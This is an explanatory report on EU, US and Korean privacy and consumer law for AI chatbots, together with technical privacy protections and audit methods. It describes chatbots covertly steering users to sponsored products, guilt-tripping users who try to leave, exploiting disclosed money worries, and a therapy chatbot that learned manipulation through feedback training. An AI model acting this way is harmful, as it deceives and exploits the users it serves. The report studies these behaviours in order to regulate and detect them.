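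In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they use or share personal information from conversations, and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone, so the orders aren't evidence that any of the seven broke the law.

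Several state rules that took effect in 2026 go further than California's Act or address AI directly:

- **Maryland** has limited companies since April to collecting and using sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a service the person requested, and it bans the sale of such data.
- **Connecticut** has required companies since July to disclose whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models.
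- **California** has had a companion chatbot law since January. It requires safety measures, such as a procedure for suicidal users, but does little to restrict the use of conversations.

Utah has a rule aimed at steering users, but it covers only mental health chatbots. Since May 2025, suppliers of these chatbots generally can't sell or share what users write, and they can't use it to choose or tailor ads, except ads for the chatbot itself. If the woman from Lyon lived in Utah, this rule would protect what she told a therapy chatbot, but probably not what she told ChatGPT about her sclerosis.

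### Why a chatbot isn't bound like a doctor

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, protects medical information only when it is held by insurers, most doctors and hospitals, or companies working for them. It would apply if a patient described her illness through an American hospital's patient website, but normally not if she typed the same words into an ordinary ChatGPT account. The GDPR protects health information regardless of the holder's profession.

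Washington State's My Health My Data Act partly closes this gap. It covers many companies outside medicine, and it applies to health facts that a company infers. Companies need consent to collect more health data than the requested service requires, and residents can sue over violations.

Professional confidentiality gives chatbot users little protection, since it binds people such as doctors and lawyers. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney–client privilege didn't protect documents that a criminal defendant had created with Claude. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, so the defendant couldn't expect confidentiality. The result might differ if a lawyer directed the use of the chatbot.

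In France, too, professional secrecy applies to the woman's neurologist but not to ChatGPT. She therefore relies on the GDPR, which gives her many rights but doesn't impose a doctor's duty of secrecy on OpenAI.

### South Korea

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, South Korea's privacy regulator penalised a company called Scatter Lab about 103 million won, then roughly $93,000, for reusing private conversations. The company had run an app that analysed people's messages to their partners, then used those messages to build a chatbot named Iruda. The app's terms had mentioned the development of new services, but the regulator decided that users couldn't have expected their messages to train a chatbot, so their consent to the app didn't cover Iruda.

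The regulator has also acted against newer chatbots. In 2023 it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, under $3,000, for reporting the March bug too late. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company in China without their consent, and downloads of the app stopped in South Korea for about two months.

### Search engines and chatbots under the same law

Neither the GDPR nor the California Consumer Privacy Act gives chatbot users separate rights. In Europe, a search for multiple sclerosis drugs and a chat about them can both be health data. The search company and the chatbot company both need a legal basis to process that data, and must answer requests for access and erasure. In the US, HIPAA normally covers neither company.

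The same privacy rules apply to chatbots and search engines, but they apply differently in practice. A chat is more likely than a short search query to include details about relatives and colleagues, who never agreed to the use of their data. Chatbot operators also find it harder to separate health data from other data, because one message can contain a diagnosis, a budget and a holiday plan.

Chatbots differ most from search engines in how they can correct or erase personal data. Since a 2014 ruling against Google, Europeans have been able to ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name, which the company can do without changing the original page. A language model has no list of links to edit. OpenAI accepts requests to correct or remove false statements about people, but says it will consider "the technical capabilities of our models". A user in Europe can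 have a conversation deleted from their account, but that doesn't change a model already trained on it.

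## Laws against manipulation and hidden advertising

An operator can store a conversation lawfully and still break the law by using it to push someone into a purchase. In the EU, the AI Act bans the most harmful manipulation by AI systems, and consumer law covers much of the rest. The United States has no such ban and relies mainly on general rules against deceptive and unfair business practices.

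### What the AI Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act deals with manipulation in two paragraphs: (a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and (b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, each applies only if the system also materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely. An authority has to establish every element.

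*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains these elements most fully, though it doesn't bind the courts. The European Commission considers a technique manipulative if it exploits biases, psychological weaknesses or anything else that makes people easy to influence, and so undermines their autonomy. One of its examples is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data, to the point of causing significant harm. The Commission also recognises that a system can learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, for instance because training on human feedback rewarded manipulation. Williams and colleagues saw this happen with their simulated therapy chatbot.

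Lawyers disagree about intent. Privacy World (2025), a legal blog, reads the guidelines as requiring the company behind a manipulative technique to have intended significant harm. That seems too strict, because Article 5 also covers systems that distort behaviour without having that aim, and under the Act's preamble the harm need not be intended.

For paragraph (b), the Commission defines vulnerabilities broadly as "cognitive, emotional, physical, and other forms of susceptibility" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025), but they must result from the person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Heavy debt or temporary unemployment can count. Loneliness alone doesn't count because anyone can be lonely, though paragraph (a) may still cover a chatbot that exploits it.

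Under paragraph (a), a system materially distorts behaviour only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To judge whether the harm is significant, the Commission looks at how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether smaller harms accumulate.

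The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and authorities have been able to impose fines since that August. There appears to be no public case of a fine for manipulation under either paragraph. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the AI Act's first enforcement test, which concerned incidents at AI labs. Lawmakers have meanwhile extended Article 5, and since December 2, 2026, it has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, as Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) explains.

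### A book, a loan and a goodbye

Suppose a chatbot, like those Salvi and colleagues tested, has hidden instructions to favour a sponsor's book. An authority could reasonably call the technique manipulative or deceptive, because the chatbot conceals the sponsorship and plays down rival books. The technique probably distorts behaviour too, since many readers end up with a book they wouldn't otherwise have picked. But paying $7 for a novel about as good as the others isn't significant harm. Paragraph (a) also mentions harm to a group, so a lawyer could argue that small losses to millions of readers add up to significant harm. No court or authority seems to have accepted that argument yet.

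A chatbot that talks a person in debt into a costly loan is much more likely to break the law. The Commission's guidelines include a very similar case, in which an algorithm aims ads for predatory financial products at people in poor districts who are desperate for money. If a woman borrows €500 at a fee of €15 per €100 every two weeks and keeps renewing the loan for six months, she pays 13 × €75 = €975 in fees and still owes the €500. For someone already in debt, that is probably significant harm. The authority would also have to show that the chatbot distorted her decision, which could be hard if she was already looking for a loan.

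The last case is a companion chatbot that uses guilt to stop someone from leaving. This is plausibly a manipulative technique, but delaying one goodbye by a minute or so, as in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, does very little harm. If the chatbot did this every night to a teenager who was losing sleep and friends, the harm could become significant. A regulator would then have to determine how much of that harm came from the chatbot and how much from everything else in the teenager's life.

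Article 5 therefore probably permits both the hidden book promotion and most guilt-laden goodbyes. A high threshold makes sense because the fines are very large and a ban on every small push would cover ordinary sales talk. But the threshold excludes influence that harms each person only slightly while affecting many people, which is the kind an operator with hundreds of millions of users can exert most easily. It also leaves unprotected those who lose no money, health or time but would object to how the chatbot influenced them.

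### Consumer and platform law in the EU

The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the EU's recent digital laws as "narrow by design". An older and broader law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, covers some of what they miss. It applies to any business that targets consumers in the EU. The European Commission calls it "a general safety net" in the explanatory part of the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive. The table compares the main EU rules.

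| Rule | Whom it binds | Is significant harm required? | Highest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Companies that provide or use AI systems | Yes, actual or reasonably likely | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Any business dealing with consumers | No | In major cross-border cases, at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | In force |
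| Digital Services Act, duties of very large search engines | ChatGPT's search function, among others | No | 6% of worldwide turnover | Applies to ChatGPT from January 2027 |
| Digital Fairness Act | Any business dealing with consumers | No | 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles | Proposal |

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is unfair if it is misleading or aggressive and likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Hiding that a sponsor pays for a book recommendation is a misleading omission if it affects what people buy, even if the book is cheap and good. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including showing search results without disclosing paid placement. It is unclear whether a chatbot's recommendations count as "search results".

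Promoting the loan could count as an aggressive practice, a category that includes knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement. New EU credit rules, which apply from November 20, 2026, also cover small short-term loans and require the lender to check whether the borrower can repay. These rules apply mainly to lenders, so they may not cover a chatbot operator that only recommends the loan.

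How the law treats the goodbye depends largely on whether staying in a free chat counts as a transactional decision. The Commission has interpreted the term that way in the past. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the Commission's new proposal would write this interpretation into the law.

The Digital Services Act has more specific rules on advertising and design, but they are hard to apply to chatbots. It requires online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, to label each ad, name who paid for it and explain the main reasons a user sees it. Platforms also can't use special category data to target ads, or design their interfaces to deceive or manipulate people. On August 31, 2026, however, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" (*Commission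 designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that the ban on manipulative design applies only to platforms. It therefore doesn't seem to apply to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's new status does bring other duties. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks of its service, pay for independent audits and publish a searchable collection of its ads, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine are unsure how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. They argue that the law might still cover ordinary chat as a system "related" to search.

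### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would ban any business with an online interface from designing that interface to deceive or manipulate consumers, which would close the gap for chatbots that aren't platforms. It would also blacklist ten tricks. In the leaked draft, which Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) summarises, these mostly involve menus and checkouts, such as a pre-ticked box for an extra product. Two could apply to a chatbot that tries to keep users from ending a conversation: presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and repeatedly asking people to change a decision they have already made.

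Article 17 of the proposal deals with prolonged use more directly. Businesses would have to let adults turn off features that encourage compulsive use, including AI that simulates a relationship to keep people talking. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and a separate one on children are the first EU legislative texts to include "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

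An off switch is weak protection because few people change their settings. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Among people who supported EU action in the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted such features to stay off until the user chose them. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing tedious and people blamed the law.

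The proposal does less for the person in debt. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) says the concerns that led to the proposal included ads that exploit financial problems or negative mental states. The Commission's preferred option included a general ban on such ads, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog did not find one in the proposal's article on personalised advertising. That article bans ads based on profiling only if they target minors or use special category data, which doesn't include debt.

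The proposal would also count people as vulnerable if they face a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the threshold is too high, since financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to a sales pitch. A chatbot operator that knows about such pressures could benefit from them long before they impair anyone's judgement in the legal sense.

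None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and Germany has objected to replacing the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Goodwin thought in 2025 that the act could enter into force by late 2027. The rules would apply 12 months later, so they are unlikely to protect anyone before late 2028.

### Deceptive and unfair practices in the United States

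The FTC Act, the main US federal consumer law, bans deceptive practices. The FTC defines these as claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A hidden sponsorship can meet that test even if it causes no significant harm. In 2020, for example, the comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC allegations that it had called its rankings of lenders objective while selling the top positions.

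The FTC has also applied the law to search engines and endorsements. Its staff told search companies in 2002 and 2013 to make paid results clearly distinguishable from others, and in 2013 added that voice assistants should identify paid results aloud. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, anyone who recommends a product should disclose a payment that the audience wouldn't expect. A chatbot that recommends a sponsor's book as if giving its own opinion seems to be a clear case for disclosure. However, these rules address whether people know about the sponsorship, and labels did little to reduce steering in the book experiment.

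A practice can also be unfair without being deceptive. To be unfair, it must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Since 1980 the FTC has accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so American law may deal better than Article 5 with minor losses spread over millions of users. But the FTC has also said that emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough, so a companion chatbot that makes people feel guilty would be hard to challenge as unfair unless it also cost them money or damaged their health.

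The US ban on "abusive" financial practices fits the loan better. It covers taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable belief that a company is acting in their interests. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned comparison websites that steering people towards financial products because of kickbacks could break this ban. The bureau withdrew the warning in 2025, but the statute hasn't changed.

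On paper, enforcement is weaker in the US than in Europe. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of winning refunds in court. The FTC can still obtain an order requiring a company to stop, and the company can be fined if it breaks that order. States also have their own consumer laws, and many allow people to sue.

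### Companion chatbots and new American laws

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for suicidal users and to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

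SB 243 has no rule against sponsored recommendations or messages that make users feel guilty for leaving. An operator could therefore comply with it and still run a companion chatbot that complains whenever an adult tries to end a conversation. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed that part.

Washington State addressed that behaviour in House Bill 2225, passed in 2026 and effective from January 2027. The law will bar companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques to keep minors engaged, including pretending to feel lonely, guilty or abandoned when a young user wants to end a conversation. It describes the replies in De Freitas and colleagues' audit much more closely than Article 5 does and doesn't require proof of significant harm, but it doesn't protect adults from them.

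Congress doesn't appear to have passed a law specifically on ads in chatbots, and the federal response so far has been mostly questions and bills. In January 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI and other operators about the risk of manipulative chatbot ads. The GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors, but it isn't mainly about advertising.

### A duty of loyalty

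Some legal scholars want a broader duty, because a list of banned tricks will always be incomplete. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin compared digital companies with doctors and lawyers, who are fiduciaries because the law requires them to act for the people who depend on them. Clients have to confide in these professionals, can't easily check their work, and trust them not to use what they learn against the client. Balkin argued that companies that collect personal data and invite trust should have similar, though narrower, duties. Chatbots fit the comparison better than most services he had in mind, because people ask them for medical and legal advice.

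Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Under such a duty, an operator would break the law by using a customer's debts against her, whether or not the loan caused significant harm. It also wouldn't matter whether a label disclosed the book's sponsor.

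One objection is that nobody can say exactly what loyalty requires. A user's interests may conflict, as when someone wants both a long chat and an early night. A company can't be sure whether recommending a good product that also pays a commission would be disloyal. Richards and Hartzog answer that judges have long applied general duties of this kind to trustees and doctors, and that legislators can add specific rules for activities such as personalisation and influence. That would probably work for clear betrayals like the loan, but operators would have to guess about ordinary recommendations until courts had decided enough cases.

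Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more basic problem in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019): directors of an American company already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may profit from advertising that harms users. Doctors can face conflicts of interest too, but medicine doesn't depend on holding patients' attention to show them ads. Khan and Pozen feared that a vague duty of loyalty to users would make such business models look respectable and distract from changing them.

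Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would earn more, so a statute could put users first. This answers the legal conflict fairly well, but the financial incentive would remain. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. That weakens the argument about shareholders a little. However, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to strike that balance, so users can't sue on that ground.

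### Proving what a chatbot did

Under any of these laws, someone has to show how the chatbot influenced people. A regulator who suspects that a television advert is misleading can record it and know that everyone saw the same thing. But a chatbot writes a different reply for each user, and each reply can look harmless. In Jiang and colleagues' study, even people who were looking for a hidden goal often misjudged the replies.

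The legal tests make proof somewhat easier for regulators. Both the EU directive and the FTC's deception standard depend on what is likely to mislead or influence a typical consumer, so a regulator can rely on a pattern across many conversations without proving why one particular person bought a book.

Someone who sues for damages usually has to prove that the chatbot changed their own decision. In the book experiment, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot merely placed one first, and 40.7% did when it also promoted it covertly. Assuming that the sales talk put nobody off, its share of those purchases was

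(40.7 − 26.8) / 40.7 ≈ 34%.

American civil courts generally require a plaintiff to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so a reader with only these figures would lose. Under ordinary persuasion, 61.2% chose a sponsored book and the same calculation gives 56%, so the reader might win. An operator that steers people more gently is therefore harder to sue, even if it affects hundreds of thousands of people.

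The best evidence is inside the company, in the hidden instructions, the sponsor contracts and the tests it ran before choosing one version of the chatbot over another. Regulators can demand such records, but they need a reason to look. ChatGPT's new status in the EU will help a little because approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study serious risks to society, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. The public collection of ads will be less useful against covert steering, since a company that hides a sponsorship is unlikely to list it there.

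Investigators may also need the conversations themselves. A court can make an operator hand over a large sample, as in the *New York Times* lawsuit, but a case about manipulation would need the conversations in which people confided the most. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, warns that existing rules on AI companions will be hard to enforce because much of the harm happens in private conversations. It proposes restricting ads on AI products that people use for emotional support or therapy. A regulator could check compliance with that rule without reading anyone's chats.

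## Product and technical protections

Manipulation is hard to prove afterwards, so protections that act beforehand matter a good deal. They can reduce what the user discloses, reduce what the operator stores, prevent anyone from linking the text to a person, or limit how much the chatbot can steer the user. The first three protect data, while the fourth deals with the chatbot's replies and has the fewest tested tools.

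### Disclosing less

Some tools rewrite a message before the user sends it. Dash and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT's saved memories, built one called Attribution Shield. It predicts what ChatGPT could save to memory from a message, so it can warn the user if that information is sensitive. It then suggests a version that asks the same thing without mentioning the user. In one of its training examples, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

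The researchers report that over 94% of the rewritten queries prevented attribution to the user, but they tested only about 36 queries. GPT-4o compared each original with its rewritten version and chose the one that attributed less to the user's own actions. It chose the rewritten version 94.4% of the time for one form of the tool and every time for another. Two of the researchers made the same comparison and got similar results. However, the test measures only whether a rewritten query is less personal than the original. If a signed-in user asks how to quit cannabis, the operator can still guess that the user takes it.

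To measure usefulness, Dash and colleagues sent the original and rewritten queries to ChatGPT and compared the meaning of the replies. Replies to the rewritten queries were about as close to the original replies as those ChatGPT gave to the original queries without the earlier conversation. Two of the researchers also judged that usefulness was preserved in 87% to 91% of cases. Nobody asked the people who wrote the queries whether the new answers would have helped them. This matters because the details that reveal a person are often the ones needed to tailor advice. Someone who asks whether their symptoms suggest diabetes gets a better answer if they include their age, weight and blood sugar. A reply to the rewritten query could be similar in meaning to the original reply but omit a warning that applies to them.

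Rescriber marks personal details in a draft and lets the user replace them or make them vaguer. Its developers tried it with 12 people and found that it helped them cut unnecessary disclosures. In Wang and colleagues' study, however, it rarely hid indirect clues. Tools like this seem to work better on explicit facts than on hints.

A rewriting tool also has to read the original message first. Dash and colleagues ran their tool on their institute's servers, using models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, which are too large for most phones. A user who got such a tool from a company would reveal the original message to that company instead.

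### Storing less

Most large chatbots offer some version of three settings.

| Setting | What it stops | What it leaves open | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off | Saved facts reaching later replies | The operator still stores the conversations | Repeating the background each time |
| Training opt-out | Future chats training new models | Storage, and use of chats for other purposes | Almost nothing |
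| Temporary chat | Memory and, usually, training | The operator's servers still handle readable text and may keep a copy for a while | No history to return to, and no personal context |

Temporary chats are the most useful of the three for a single sensitive question, and in the tests by Jazlan and colleagues they also kept conversation content from outside trackers. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety reasons, and Google announced a 72-hour limit on retention when it introduced the feature in Gemini. Users have no way to check whether the operator honors any of the three settings.

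The surest way to keep a conversation off an operator's servers is to run the model on the user's own device. Apple does this for the simpler requests to Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. An attacker then has no central store of conversations to break into. The main drawback is lower quality, because a phone can run only a fairly small model. Axios points out that the protection also ends when the user passes a request to an outside service such as ChatGPT. An assistant that carries out tasks across several apps also needs deep access to the data in them. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes this tension with privacy in Apple's upgraded Siri.

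### Sealed servers

Harder requests need a larger model on a server, and that server has to work on readable text. Sealed processing tries to make sure that nobody else can read it, including the company that runs the server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains how Apple's version works:

1. Apple records a fingerprint of each version of the server software in a public log. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the software changes, and Apple can't remove an entry unnoticed.
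2. The user's device asks for available servers. Each one has to prove, with keys built into its hardware, which software it is running. This proof is called attestation.
3. The device encrypts the request so that only servers with a fingerprint from the log can open it.
4. The request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's IP address from Apple.
5. The server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data. Apple's staff have no remote login, and each restart makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

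Outsiders can check much of this. Apple publishes the software images, gives researchers a version they can run on a Mac, and pays for reports of flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one such flaw, whose finder received $150,000.

Users still have to take some things on trust. Apple can take up to 90 days to publish a new version, so devices may use software that no outsider has yet inspected. Users also have to trust the hardware, which since June 2026 has included other companies' products. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Nvidia and Intel chips in Google's data centres. For the parts most able to leak data, Apple requires proof from at least two independent suppliers. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

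Meta announced a similar system for chatbot conversations in May 2026. Its *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says that nobody, "not even Meta", can read an Incognito Chat with Meta AI. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the technical design. The server keeps nothing between messages, so the user's device resends the earlier conversation with each new message. Two outside companies run the log and the relay. WhatsApp users can export a report of what their phone sent and which software received it.

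Web search is one way that personal data can leave the sealed system. If a question needs current information, the model writes up to five search queries, which go in plain text to Meta and then to a search engine. Meta says it doesn't attach the user's identity, lets users see the queries or turn search off, and limits each query to 100 characters, though that is enough for a diagnosis and the name of a town.

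Security firms tested the underlying system before Incognito Chat existed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious. In one, the server loaded some settings after taking its own fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to run code that copied every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the server as genuine. In another, someone who had broken into a server once could have reused its old proof of authenticity indefinitely to impersonate it.

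Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues, partly fixed four, and chose to leave the other eight, which were minor. Trail of Bits concluded that sealed processing can work, but only with great care over details, and that other companies are likely to make the same mistakes. Advanced physical attacks on the chips also remain a concern.

Sealed processing is still much better than an ordinary temporary chat, because an operator that wanted to keep secret files on its users would have to defeat its own security and risk discovery. The drawback is that the chatbot remembers less. Axios notes that Apple's approach limits how much history the company can use for personalisation.

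### Linking less

An operator can also receive the text without learning who wrote it. Duck.ai, a chatbot service from the search company DuckDuckGo, removes the user's IP address before passing questions to other companies' models, according to Jazlan and colleagues. Apple and Meta use relays for the same purpose.

If an operator can't tell whose request it is handling, it can't look up that person's old conversations or slip special instructions into a particular customer's chat, but it can still steer everyone in the same way.

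Operators of ordinary chatbots could also reduce linking. Jazlan and colleagues recommend keeping users' questions out of page titles and hiding conversations from session-replay tools, neither of which would take anything away from users.

These protections don't help when the text or its style identifies the author. Unlinked services also tend to lack conveniences, such as a chat history that syncs between phone and laptop.

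### Why data protections don't stop persuasion

A chatbot can use what someone has just told it to persuade them, even if the conversation is deleted afterwards. Suppose a parent opens an Incognito Chat, writes that money is tight and asks for a family tent. The sealed server has to give the model the whole message to get a useful answer. If the hidden instructions favour a sponsor, the model can use the parent's worry about money as a sales argument, as many models did in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, and the server can still delete everything as promised. The same applies to a model on the user's own phone, since its developer could have trained it to favour certain products.

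Protecting users from steering requires examining the replies or whatever produces them. OpenAI says it uses separate systems for ads and answers. This separation can keep advertisers from editing a reply, but it doesn't restrain the operator.

Operators can also publish the instructions they give their chatbots. xAI promised to do so after Grok's "white genocide" replies, and Anthropic publishes the main instructions for its Claude apps. Anyone can then search them for a sentence that favours a sponsor. But published instructions don't include a user's saved memories, the products the search step retrieved or the effects of training. Readers also can't tell whether the chatbot received the published text.

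Sealed processing could solve that last problem. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on an earlier WhatsApp feature confirms that Meta's outside log already contains fingerprints of its instructions. If Meta also published the instructions, researchers could compute the fingerprint themselves and compare it with the log. Meta currently keeps both the instructions and the models private, so outsiders can examine what it tells the chatbot to do much less thoroughly than its claim that it doesn't read the chats.

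### A second model as a checker

A second model could also read the advice and warn the user about bias. However, the detection programs in Jiang and colleagues' study performed poorly, which suggests that a checker that sees only the conversation might too.

A checker that could also see the full list of products and prices would have an easier task, because it could notice when a reply left out a cheaper equivalent. The checker should be independent of the operator, since an operator that steers its users has little reason to install a good one. The user would face some delay, false alarms and another party reading the conversation.

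Warnings can help if they are accurate. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues found that an alert about biased rankings cut the shift in voting preferences from 39.0% to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results so that both candidates got equal treatment removed the effect. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test with real chatbot users in which a second model gives the warnings.

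A simple protection is for users to ask the chatbot for a neutral comparison before asking for advice. In *Just Ask for a Table*, this almost eliminated recommendations of the more expensive, sponsored flight, though the customers were simulated. The approach also depends on the user knowing what to compare.

### Audits with matched users

Auditors can look for steering without access to an operator's records by sending in test users who differ in only one respect and comparing the replies. Investigators have long used this method to find discrimination in housing and hiring. It also suits chatbots whose operators can't read users' conversations, because the auditors have both sides of their own. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise such a system, and matched test users are part of the answer.

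Suppose the same family tent costs $240 at one shop and $290 at another, with identical delivery and returns. Two new accounts ask a chatbot where to buy it. One adds, "Money is very tight this month," and the other adds, "The weather is very wet this month." Everything else is the same, including the plan, location and time of day.

A good adviser might also give the two users different replies, perhaps mentioning second-hand tents to the worried parent or putting more stress on the lower price. The auditors should therefore decide in advance what would count against the chatbot. In this test, it would be recommending the $290 shop, which offers the buyer nothing for the extra $50. If the chatbot recommends that shop more often to the worried parent, the money worry is making its advice worse. If it recommends the shop equally often to both users, it may favour the shop, but it isn't exploiting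 the worry.

One question from each account would show almost nothing, because a chatbot partly chooses its words at random. Suppose it recommends the dearer shop 20% of the time to everyone. The chance that the worried parent gets the bad recommendation and the other parent doesn't is

0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16.

About one audit in six would therefore look like exploitation when there was none.

Now suppose the auditors run each version 300 times, and the chatbot recommends the dearer shop 90 times to the worried parent and 60 times to the other. The rates are 30% and 20%, and the margin of error on the difference is

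1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/300 + 0.20 × 0.80/300) ≈ 0.069.

The true difference is probably between about 3 and 17 percentage points, which is good evidence of an effect. With only 20 runs each, the same rates would have a margin of error of about 27 points, and the auditors couldn't tell whether there was an effect.

The runs also have to be independent. If one account asks 300 times with memory on, the earlier answers may affect the later ones. Operators often test different versions of a chatbot on different accounts, so two accounts might get different answers for reasons unrelated to money. The auditors can deal with both problems by using many accounts, clearing memory between runs and swapping the two sentences between accounts halfway through.

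To test the effect of stored data, they would mention the worry in one conversation and ask about the tent in a new one a week later. If a gap appeared only with memory on, the saved information would probably be the cause. The test still wouldn't show whether someone at the company intended the gap or the model learned it in training.

Invented users are a weak substitute for real ones, because they lack years of past conversations and an operator may learn to recognise them. Auditors can also miss a bias that affects only some products or a few kinds of people. They could reduce these problems by having volunteers ask the same questions from their own accounts, as Wang, Ho and Koyejo did. The volunteers would have to let the auditors see some of the information their chatbots have about them.
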